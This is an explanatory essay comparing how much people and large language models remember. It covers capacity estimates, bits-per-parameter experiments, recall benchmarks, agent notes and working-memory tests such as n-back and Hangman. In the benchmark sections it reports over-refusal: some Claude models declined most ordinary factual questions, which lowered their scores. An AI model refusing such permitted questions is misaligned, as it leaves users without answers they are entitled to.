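or just under 4 gigabytes. Genes also help determine how the brain is wired. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits. Even if every base affected the brain independently, this would add only 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. By this reckoning, the synapses could hold about 10,000 times as much as a person would ever need to store.

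The limit is generous because nobody stays awake for a century or remembers everything. However, people can take in information faster than the rate used here. The champion who memorised a deck of cards took in 17.7 bits per second, and ordinary adults read at about 20. At 20 bits per second, the limit would be nearly 8 gigabytes.

Reports of photographic memory would raise the estimate much further if they were reliable. The strongest case is a woman known as Elizabeth, whom researchers tested around 1970. They showed one of her eyes a pattern of random dots and, hours or days later, showed the other eye a second pattern. She said she could combine the two in her mind and see a three-dimensional shape, which would require remembering the first pattern in detail. Smith calculates that someone who stored a million-dot pattern every 15 minutes for 50 years would need about 10¹³ bits, assuming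 10 bits per dot. But he notes that the shapes were simple, so she could have identified them by remembering perhaps 1 per cent of the dots.

Zheng and Meister doubt the case because no supporting reports have followed, and because someone with such a memory should easily win memory contests. They also examined an artist who paints detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. Even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, from a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in only about 4 bits per second.

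A more serious objection is that people may learn things they cannot report. *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz, 2017) describes an experiment in which people watched a rapid series of words printed over pictures and looked for repeated words. Nobody had told them to remember the pictures, but they later recognised them at rates substantially above chance, so attention is not essential for learning.

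A new picture appeared every 0.7 seconds, so if each had left 13.8 bits in memory, the figure from the experiment with 2,500 objects, people would have been learning about 20 bits per second from pictures they were trying to ignore. Even a lifetime of learning at that rate would only triple Zheng and Meister's limit. To raise the limit much further, people would have to retain far more from unnoticed learning than recognition tests have detected. LeCun's argument about what children see is compatible with this. At the lower rate measured in the optic nerve, a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁵ bits, and retaining a thousandth of them would put the total at about thirty times the limit. Nobody has shown that children retain so much, but tests of words and pictures would probably miss knowledge such as how to catch a ball.

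### Choosing a figure for a comparison

The estimates differ by a factor of 500,000 mainly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Bits | What it counts | What to compare it with in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 10⁹ | What people learn and can still show in a test | Knowledge that tests can recover from the parameters |
| Lifetime intake | 3 × 10¹⁰ | What a person could take in without forgetting | Information in the training data |
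| Synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | States that the brain's connections could take | The number of parameters times the bits used for each |

Landauer's estimate is about a thirtieth of the intake limit. He used 2 bits per second instead of 10, which accounts for a factor of five. His 70 years of 16-hour days contain less than half as many seconds as a century without sleep, and forgetting accounts for the rest. The roughly 16,000-fold gap between the intake limit and the synapse count is harder to explain. It could reflect redundancy, synapses that serve other purposes, or learning that nobody has measured.

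The comparison can reverse depending on whether it uses raw or usable capacity. The brain has about 30 times the raw capacity of Mistral Large 4, but in the earlier example, the model had 2,100 times a person's usable capacity. Both results can be true because the brain may use its capacity very inefficiently for storing facts.

Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is the best starting point for most questions about what a person or a model knows, with a plausible range up to Smith's 10 billion. The estimate of 12.5 million bits for English is more suitable for a narrower question, such as how much vocabulary each has learned, provided the test of the model is equally narrow.

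## Estimating how much an AI system stores

To measure what people had learned, Landauer first had to work out what they already knew or could guess. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch only on invented facts. Such experiments have produced capacity estimates of 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, depending on what the model has to learn and how it is trained.

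### Models trained on invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote software to generate biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person has a gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random. There are 300 possible universities, so recording which one a person attended takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. The six attributes together carry 47.6 bits, and in the largest set each name adds about 3 more. The 20 million biographies therefore contain about a billion bits, which matches Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers.

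They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies, using the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Each fact appeared many times, in varying words. After training, they checked what probability the model gave to each correct fact. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 has learned all 8.2 bits. If it gives a probability of one half, it still lacks 1 bit and has learned 7.2. The capacity is then

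bits per parameter = (bits in the facts − bits the model still lacks) ÷ number of parameters

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned a set of facts almost perfectly if storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter.

A model might complete a familiar sentence without being able to use the fact in it. To check, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions about most of what they had stored. Only models filled to capacity did noticeably worse, with accuracy lower by a factor of 1.2. The figure of 2 bits therefore measures usable capacity.

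How much an AI system stores depends heavily on how it is trained, as the approximate results below show. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training text.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | 1.5 |
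| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | 0.7 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths of the text useless | 0.05 |
| The same, with a marker in front of the useful text | 0.5 |

Quantisation, or rounding the parameters, makes a model smaller and faster. The models had 16-bit parameters during training, but half of those bits were unnecessary for storing facts.

The mixture-of-experts models used less than 9 per cent of their parameters for each token, but stored nearly as much per parameter as ordinary models. This supports using the total parameter count to estimate how much Mistral Large 4 stores.

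The useless text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. It reduced the capacity for useful facts twentyfold, while repetitive filler did not reduce it. With a marker at the start of each useful passage, the useless biographies reduced capacity only twofold, because the model learned which passages to memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name could serve as such a marker.

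### Random strings and random labels

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead of natural language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. Because no part of such a string helps to predict the rest, a model can do better than chance only by memorising it.

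Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorised small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the number of bits they stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. On average, models stored 3.5 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers. They give 3.6 bits per parameter as their main result and consider it a lower bound, because training may not find the most compact way to store the data.

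Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a capacity of only 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying how small models, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, learn arithmetic, and wanted to know how much those models could memorise. They gave the models random sequences of four tokens, each with a random label from a list of 115, and counted only the 6.8 bits in each label.

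The three results probably differ mainly because the researchers counted different information. Morris and colleagues counted every token in a string. Song and Ye's models had to tell thousands of sequences apart, but the information needed for this was not counted, much as if someone who had learned a phone book were tested only on the last digit of each number. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments fall in between, since they counted names and facts but not whatever the models learned about the surrounding sentences.

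Training methods probably matter too. Song and Ye set weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, at least 50 times as high as in the main biography experiments. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the model during training. Both methods discourage memorising. Numerical precision can't explain their low result, because they used 32-bit numbers, which slightly increased capacity in the experiment with random strings.

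The most suitable figure to compare with Landauer's estimate is 2 bits per parameter, because it covers facts that a model can produce when asked. The figure of 3.6 bits is closer to a measure of how much arbitrary data the parameters could hold.

### What a trillion parameters could hold

If these results held for a model as large as Mistral Large 4, its 1.05 trillion parameters would store the following amounts.

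| Bits per parameter | Total bits | Gigabytes | Multiple of Landauer's billion bits | Share of the synapse estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 trillion | 105 | 840 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 2.1 trillion | 260 | 2,100 | 0.42% |
| 3.6 | 3.8 trillion | 470 | 3,800 | 0.76% |

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the model would store 2,000 to 4,000 times as much as Landauer estimated a person remembers, but less than a hundredth of the upper bound from counting synapses. Smith's higher estimate of 10 billion bits for a person lowers the ratio to between 200 and 400.

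Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 1 per cent of 2.1 trillion bits. That is under 0.7 bits per word, compared with the roughly 5 bits that a reader gains from each word of a text. The difference is plausible because books repeat each other's facts and much of the information in a sentence is in its wording. The estimate is an informed guess, since nobody has counted the knowledge in Wikipedia.

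### Why a real model may store less

Mistral Large 4 is about 2,000 times as large as the largest model in the biography experiments and 50,000 times as large as the largest in the random-string experiments. The results were steady across the sizes tested, which is encouraging, but no experiment of this kind has used a model with close to a trillion parameters.

A bigger problem is the amount of training text required. An invented biography carries about 50 bits and is about 80 tokens long. To fill 2.1 trillion bits, a model would have to learn about 42 billion people. With 1,000 exposures each, the text would run to

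42 billion × 1,000 × 80 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than a two-hundredth of that. With only 100 exposures, the model would store half as much and need about 170 trillion tokens, which is still 11 times the 15 trillion. Facts may be denser in real text than in these biographies, but real text also contains a lot of useless material. It seems unlikely that any current model is full of well-learned facts.

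Facts also share a model's capacity with everything else it learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then increasingly replaced those details with general patterns. The model trained on 15 trillion tokens had 8 billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it could hold about 29 billion bits. At 4 bits per token, its training text contained about 60 trillion bits, so the model could have kept at most about one bit in 2,000.

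Rounding can reduce the total further. If a provider rounded the parameters of Mistral Large 4 to 4 bits, and this reduced storage as much as it did in the small models, the total would fall to about 735 billion bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method, and they suggest that accounting for the rounding during training might avoid much of the loss.

Nearly all of these problems lower the estimate, so it is safer to treat 2.1 trillion bits as a rough upper limit on the factual knowledge Mistral Large 4 could store than as a measure of how much it actually stores.

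### Inferring a model's size from rare facts

If capacity depends on the number of parameters, it should be possible to estimate the size of a closed model from the facts it has stored. Li (2026) tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. Some ask for the year in which a little-known museum or university opened. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author.

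Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty by putting them to six models of increasing size. A question that a 32-billion-parameter model got wrong and a 235-billion-parameter model got right went into the fourth level, for example. He then tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = α × log₁₀(number of parameters) + β

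The slope α was 15.9, meaning that the share of questions a model answered correctly rose by 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The same line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
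| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The ranges are wide because a small change in the score changes the estimate a lot. One percentage point changes it by about 16 per cent, and 8 points by a factor of 3.2. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. But the method put a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at 490 billion and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion. Only two of the model sizes used to fit the line are above a trillion parameters, so estimates in that range are especially uncertain.

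The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is probably low because the model declined to answer far more often than earlier versions did, not because it is small. The test scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so Li treats the estimates for models that often decline to answer as lower bounds.

The scoring rule also has a large effect on the estimates. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, penalised wrong answers and put GPT-5.5 Pro at 10.3 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the scoring code did not match its description, and their corrected estimate was 1.5 trillion. Li then dropped the penalty, removed ambiguous questions and arrived at 5.3 trillion. Estimates for the same model have varied sevenfold. The method may be able to tell a 100-billion-parameter model from a 3-trillion-parameter one, but it can't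 settle whether GPT-5.5 is larger than Claude Fable 5.

The results for open models are more reliable because their sizes are known. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41 per cent, in line with the experiments on invented biographies. Newer models also scored no higher on these facts than older models of the same size. Li contrasted this with reasoning tests, on which small models have improved quickly. A better training method can teach a model to solve equations more efficiently, but it can't reduce the number of separate facts, such as the years in which museums opened, that the model has to store.

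Li also looked at which facts models know, including whether they recognised 345 computer scientists. An average of 7 per cent of models recognised those with fewer than 100 citations, and 59 per cent recognised those with more than 10,000. But citations explained only about a third of the variation. Tri Dao had about 3,000 citations and every model recognised him, probably because many web pages mention his widely used software, FlashAttention. Models were also much more likely to know a famous place's name than its founding year, which fewer pages mention. These results fit the finding that storage depends on the number of exposures.

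### Recalling facts without search

A model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5 per cent of the questions in the second-hardest level of Li's test when it replied directly, and 46.4 per cent when it could reason first. Its parameters didn't change, so the extra answers must have come from better retrieval or better guessing. Across 30 models tested both ways, reasoning raised the overall score by only 2.3 percentage points on average, and lowered it for some models.

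A model's score also depends on how often it declines to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85 per cent of the fifth-level questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 per cent. Overall, the newer model scored 51 per cent and the older one 73 per cent. The newer model is unlikely to have learned so much less, but a test that counts only correct answers can't rule that out.

Several organisations publish tests of recall in which models may not use a search engine. One of these, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 short factual questions. LLM Stats' *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score when the test was released, 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. The score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. A model that attempts every question and gets 55.6 per cent right scores 55.6, while one that attempts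 half and gets 80 per cent of those right scores 53.3.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which reports the institute's own runs of the test, shows how much refusals can distort such scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 per cent. In August 2026, Epoch began telling models not to abstain and withdrew its earlier scores. The new instruction gives a better measure of what a model has stored, although the old one was closer to what a user would see.

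AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in six subject areas. Its index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. Refusals count as zero. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 16 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 14. A model that answered every question would score 33 if about two-thirds of its answers were right.

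Lack of space can't explain these scores. If the answer to each of the 6,000 questions took 20 bits, they would all fit in 120,000 bits, or 60,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The models miss answers because the facts were too rare in the training text or because they fail to retrieve what they have stored. Most people would probably do far worse on the same questions, so the models may still have a large advantage over any one person. But the scores show that a capacity of 2.1 trillion bits doesn't amount to that much dependable knowledge.

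### Search engines, databases and notes

A model with a search engine can look up facts that it can't recall. Google DeepMind scores recall without tools and answering questions with search in separate parts of its FACTS tests.

A fair comparison gives the model and the person the same access to information. If the model can search the web, the person should be able to as well, since otherwise the test mostly measures the value of the search engine. In that case she should also have any notes she would normally keep. If she has to answer from memory, the model should too. Both should have the same amount of time, or the results should include how long each took.

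With equal access, as in the earlier example of a shared archive, the model's advantage is mostly speed. Suppose the answer is somewhere in a 100,000-token manual. GPT-6 Astra took 3.6 seconds to process a prompt of that length, while an adult reading 5 tokens per second would need more than five and a half hours. A good index that leads to a 500-token page would cut the person's time to at most 100 seconds, removing most of the model's advantage for a single question. The advantage returns when the answer depends on details scattered throughout the manual, because the person then has to read all of it.

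People can also add to their external stores, but slowly. A person who typed notes at 4 bits per second for an hour a day would produce about 260 million bits in 50 years, roughly a quarter of Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. A model writing continuously at 400 bits per second would produce as much in under eight days. Either could save copies of existing documents far faster than it could write new ones.

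### Learning after release

Models are much weaker than people at adding to their long-term memory. Their parameters normally stay fixed after release, so a user's name given in one conversation isn't available in the next unless it is stored externally and supplied again. People remember many events after a single experience. In the experiment with 2,500 objects, participants saw each object once and later recognised most of them.

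Developers can add knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. This usually takes repetition. In Song and Ye's experiments, the number of passes through the data depended on how much of the model's capacity the data would fill, according to the formula

passes ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the fraction filled. Data that would fill 2 per cent of the capacity took about 15 passes, and data that would fill half took about 3,100. A large model with plenty of spare capacity should therefore learn a small set of facts fairly quickly. The formula comes from tiny models trained from scratch under conditions that discourage memorising, however, so the exact numbers may not apply to fine-tuning a large one.

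Repeating a fact in the same wording is not enough for a model to learn to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on a single fixed version of each biography could complete its sentences but answered almost no questions about the person. A company that fine-tuned a model on one copy of its staff handbook might therefore get a model that can reproduce the handbook but can't answer a question about how many days of leave a new employee has. Rewriting the text in many ways helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model write 40 versions of each biography, the trained models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, so the different wordings took up little extra space.

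Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because each parameter helps to store many facts, so changing it to store a new one alters the others. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from models that were nearly full, the models lost much more than that layer's share of their knowledge, a sign of this overlap. Li cites *Continual memorization of factoids in language models* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues found that models gradually lost isolated facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning.

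Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training text with the new, so that the model continues to train on it. They can also freeze the original parameters and train a small set of additional ones. Allen-Zhu and Li used such additions to train their models to answer questions, but the facts were already in the original parameters. Mixing in old text requires more computation, and a small set of additional parameters can store only a little new knowledge. At 2 bits each, 10 million of them would hold at most 20 million bits, enough for about 400,000 of the invented people.

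People also often need repetition to memorize facts. Few would remember a stranger's birth date, university and employer after hearing them once, and students usually need several attempts to learn a list of foreign words. A model can use a new fact immediately after reading it once, as long as the text stays in its context window, but it has no routine way to move that fact into its parameters without disturbing what is already there.

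### Agents that keep notes

Developers mostly get around this by having models write things down. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by using tools, can save notes in a file and read them later. GPT-6 Astra takes about two seconds to write a 100-token note at its low-effort speed of 50 tokens per second. Saving a note requires no training and leaves the model's existing knowledge intact.

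Notes are especially useful when a task is too long for the context window. In these cases, coding agents have usually summarised the work so far and continued from the summary. Each summary can omit something important, such as why an attempted repair failed. If each summary kept 90 per cent of the details still needed, about 35 per cent would remain after ten summaries.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, an alternative to compressing the same material repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that the notes left out. OpenAI released this as an experimental feature and planned to make it the default within weeks. The design resembles how a careful person on a long project keeps the main points in a short notebook and the rest in a full archive.

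An agent that wrote 20,000 tokens of notes a day would fill a context window of 1 million tokens in 50 days. After that, it could no longer read all its notes before starting work and would have to search them. Searching works only if the agent suspects that a relevant note exists and uses words that match it. Suppose it once recorded that a supplier's invoices round prices incorrectly, and months later it has to find out why a budget is off by a few cents. A person who had dealt with those invoices might remember them without trying, but the agent has to think of looking for notes on rounding.

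## Comparing working memory in people and language models

An agent has to read a note into its context before it can act on it, much as a person has to call a fact to mind. People can keep about three to seven items in mind at once, depending on the test. Leading models can take in about a million tokens, but they may be able to hold and combine only a few things they have not written down.

### How psychologists measure working memory

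The simplest test is the digit span. An examiner reads out random digits, about one per second, and the person repeats them. The span is the longest list the person can usually repeat without a mistake. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the human average as seven digits, or five in reverse order. Reversing is harder because the person has to rearrange the digits while remembering them.

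Change detection tasks test visual memory. In a widely copied experiment that Steven Luck and Edward Vogel published in 1997, people saw coloured squares for a tenth of a second, and again after a gap of just under a second. They had to say whether one had changed colour. They made very few mistakes with up to three squares, but more and more as the number increased from four.

In a common version of the test, the second display asks about only one square, which makes it possible to correct for guessing. Suppose a person remembers K of the N squares, always answers correctly about those, and guesses "changed" with probability g about the rest. If h is how often she reports a real change and f is how often she reports one that didn't happen, then

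h = K/N + (1 − K/N) × g

f = (1 − K/N) × g

Subtracting the second line from the first gives K = N × (h − f). Someone shown eight squares who reports a change in 60 per cent of the trials that have one, and in 15 per cent of the trials that don't, remembers 8 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 3.6 squares.

In the n-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. In 2-back, for example, the third letter of K, T, K is a match. At every step, people have to add a letter to their mental list and drop the oldest, so the task tests updating as well as storage. According to Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, people's performance typically drops sharply at n = 3.

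### Seven items or four

The psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous in a 1956 paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and put the limit of working memory at about four items. Miller's number applies when people can use any memory tricks they like, and Cowan's applies when the experimenter prevents them from doing so.

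One of those tricks is rehearsal, or silently repeating the list. Experimenters can prevent it by making people repeat an irrelevant word aloud, or by stopping a list without warning so that people don't know which items to rehearse. The other is chunking. Someone who hears 5550142 as 555, 01 and 42 has three chunks to remember instead of seven digits. At about two digits per chunk, four chunks are enough for a span of seven or eight digits.

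Practice can make chunks much larger. In a 1980 study, a student raised his digit span from 7 to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast mile. His span for letters stayed at about six, which suggests that practice with digits did not help him hold more chunks of other kinds.

Miller's own evidence that the limit does not depend on bits was that people could repeat about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words. The binary digits carry 9 bits. If the words come from a list of a thousand, they carry about 50. Cowan's number leads to the same conclusion:

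7 random digits: 7 × log₂ 10 ≈ 23 bits

4 random words from a vocabulary of 40,000: 4 × log₂ 40,000 ≈ 61 bits

The shorter list contains more than twice as much information. Each word can carry 15 bits because the person already knows 40,000 words and only has to remember which ones she heard. A chunk works rather like a pointer to something in long-term memory, so how many bits it carries depends on how much is stored there.

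Psychologists disagree about why the limit exists. Some think people have a fixed number of slots. Others think people divide a limited resource among the items, so they remember each colour less precisely when they remember more squares. A third explanation is interference, in which people confuse similar items with one another. The executive attention hypothesis, which Gong and colleagues discuss, holds that people have a limited ability to keep their attention on what matters when other information competes for it. The explanation affects what to expect of machines, because a fixed number of slots might be peculiar to brains, but interference could affect any system that works on several similar items at once.

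### The size of the key-value cache

A model's nearest physical counterpart to working memory is the key-value cache. In the standard design, each token takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values. A head is a part of a layer that compares tokens in its own way, and the head dimension is how many numbers make up each key or value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024 that took part in several of the experiments below, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each and a head dimension of 128. With 2 bytes per number, it needs

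2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A full context window of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB of memory. At 1 million tokens, the same design would need 328 GB, which is more than the 288 GB on a Rubin chip and over twice the size of the model's parameters.

Developers can shrink the cache in several ways. Llama has 64 attention heads in each layer, but groups of eight share one set of keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. DeepSeek V3 compresses the cache further by storing 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers and recovering the keys and values for every head from those. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 70,000 bytes per token, or 70 GB at 1 million tokens, even though the model has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama. In OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, every second layer keeps only the latest 128 tokens, which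 roughly halves the cache for a long document, but those layers can't access earlier tokens.

A million tokens of English carry about 4 million bits of information, or half a megabyte, however large the model's cache is. The rest of the 328 GB or 70 GB is space that a particular design uses to make the text quick to consult, so a model with a more compact cache does not have a smaller working memory.

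Leading models in late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Mistral Large 4 is one example, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra must come close, since Epoch AI tested their reading with prompts of up to 900,000 tokens. A million tokens is 250,000 times as many items as the four chunks in Cowan's estimate of human working memory, but the ratio means little unless a context window counts as working memory.

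### A memory or a page

On one reading, a language model's context is its working memory. The context is temporary, it has a fixed limit, and whatever the model takes from a document or a conversation has to pass through it. In the standard design, the model automatically compares each new token with all the earlier ones, while a person with a book on her desk has to remember that a passage exists, find it and read it at about 5 tokens per second. The model's cache also holds the results of processing the words, such as which person "she" refers to. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that matching keys against what the model needs next closely resembles how some psychologists think people retrieve earlier words when they understand a sentence.

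Models can also show something like proactive interference in people, where older information gets in the way of newer information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang (2025) gave models a version of a psychological test for this and concluded that they need to become better at suppressing irrelevant content.

On the other reading, the context is a page that the model can reread, and its working memory is what it can hold and combine internally without writing it down. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reading. In a human test, the digits or letters disappear and the person has to keep them in mind, whereas a model still has them in its context when it answers. A person who could look at the list could easily repeat 50 digits too, and that would not show that she had an exceptional memory.

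| | Context as working memory | Context as a page |
|---|---|---|
| What counts for the model | Everything in the context window | Results it has computed but not written |
| A suitable test | Recalling or updating a list in the context | Keeping a secret, or planning without notes |
| The same conditions for a person | Text in front of her | Nothing in front of her |

The first reading is more useful for predicting how a model will do a job, because the model has its context while it works. The second is better for studying how much thinking a model can do without writing it out. Experiments on models have used both, though not always deliberately.

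### The n-back task for models

Gong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 50 sequences of 24 letters for each value of n from 1 to 3, with eight matches in each sequence. They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well someone tells matches from non-matches, and set the limit at the value of n where d′ fell to about 1. For GPT-3.5 that limit was 3, the same as for people. Its performance still declined as n increased when they told it after each answer whether it had been right, and when they asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond n = 3 because of the cost.

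They suggested the limit might come from the model's architecture. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang proposed more specifically that attention, the mechanism that compares tokens, could be responsible. But a limit of three letters is strange for a model that had the whole sequence in its context.

Hu and Lewis found a simpler explanation for at least part of it. They had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, so a wrong answer showed which letter the model had used.

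| Share of letters named correctly | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Hu and Lewis asked for 2-back, Qwen did 1-back almost every time. A person who did that would have misunderstood the instructions, however good or bad their memory was. Gemma started with the right task and drifted into 1-back about halfway through. Its own mistakes seem to have contributed to the drift, because it drifted more when the researchers inserted 1-back answers earlier in the conversation.

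Llama 3.1 70B kept to the task even at 10-back, where it named the right letter 57 per cent of the time, or 72 per cent after worked examples of the easier versions. Random guessing among the 20 letters would have given 5 per cent. On the usual question, whether the two letters were the same, it was correct 72 per cent of the time without the extra examples, only 5 points better than always answering "different".

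### Digits forwards and backwards

The digit span separates storage from manipulation more clearly. De Langis and colleagues tested six open models from 2024, and all of them repeated 50 digits with at least 99 per cent accuracy. When they had to repeat 15 digits in reverse order, their accuracy ranged from zero for the smallest model to 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models, and finds that those with better backward spans also scored higher on two tests of abstract reasoning.

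These failures are hard to explain on either reading. The models still had the digits in context, so its size can't have been the problem. But a person could easily read 15 digits backwards from a page by moving a finger to the left, while a model has to work out internally which digit comes next. The abstract of *Backward Digit Span* attributes such limits to interference while a system is rearranging information, which could arise even if the system stores everything perfectly.

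Other results in the study by de Langis and colleagues also suggest that storage rarely limits models' performance. On the operation span task, which involves checking sums while remembering numbers, the models scored 92 to 99 per cent and people about 53 per cent. On a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning, every model scored below the 70 to 80 per cent that people typically get.

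### Keeping a secret

Several experiments have asked models to think of something without saying what it is. Huang and colleagues put a message into the conversation in which the model claimed to have chosen a number from 1 to 10. They then asked, in separate trials, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If someone has a number in mind and answers truthfully, the shares of "yes" answers for the ten numbers must add up to 1. Seven of the 17 models never answered "yes", so their shares added up to 0.

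GPT-4o's August 2024 version came close to 1, with a total of 1.09, but this was probably a coincidence. When the choice was from 1 to 3, its total rose to 2.18, so it must often have answered yes to more than one number. Even a total of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number, because a model that answered yes at random a tenth of the time would get the same total.

In another of their games, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. In a control condition that named the object in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158 games. Huang and colleagues see the contradictions as a sign that GPT-4o had no object in mind, but naming the object made so little difference that most of them probably had another cause.

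In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a better test and prove why models fail it. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. Chat software commonly deletes a model's hidden reasoning after each reply, so on the next turn a model playing host sees only the public conversation. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The host should say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the model sees the same conversation in both cases, so it gives each answer with the same probability whichever word it chose.

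The proof requires the word to vary from game to game, because a model that always chose "jazz" could recompute its choice on every turn without storing anything.

To test this, the researchers let four open models play for four turns and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they named one of five candidates that fitted the answers so far and asked whether it was the secret. The model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. In a second game, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

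| What the model could see | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and short private notes | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space the full reasoning needed. Four existing memory systems gave little or no help in most cases, because they store what the participants said and nobody had said the secret. Baldelli and colleagues also document the failure in the ordinary chat versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from late 2025.

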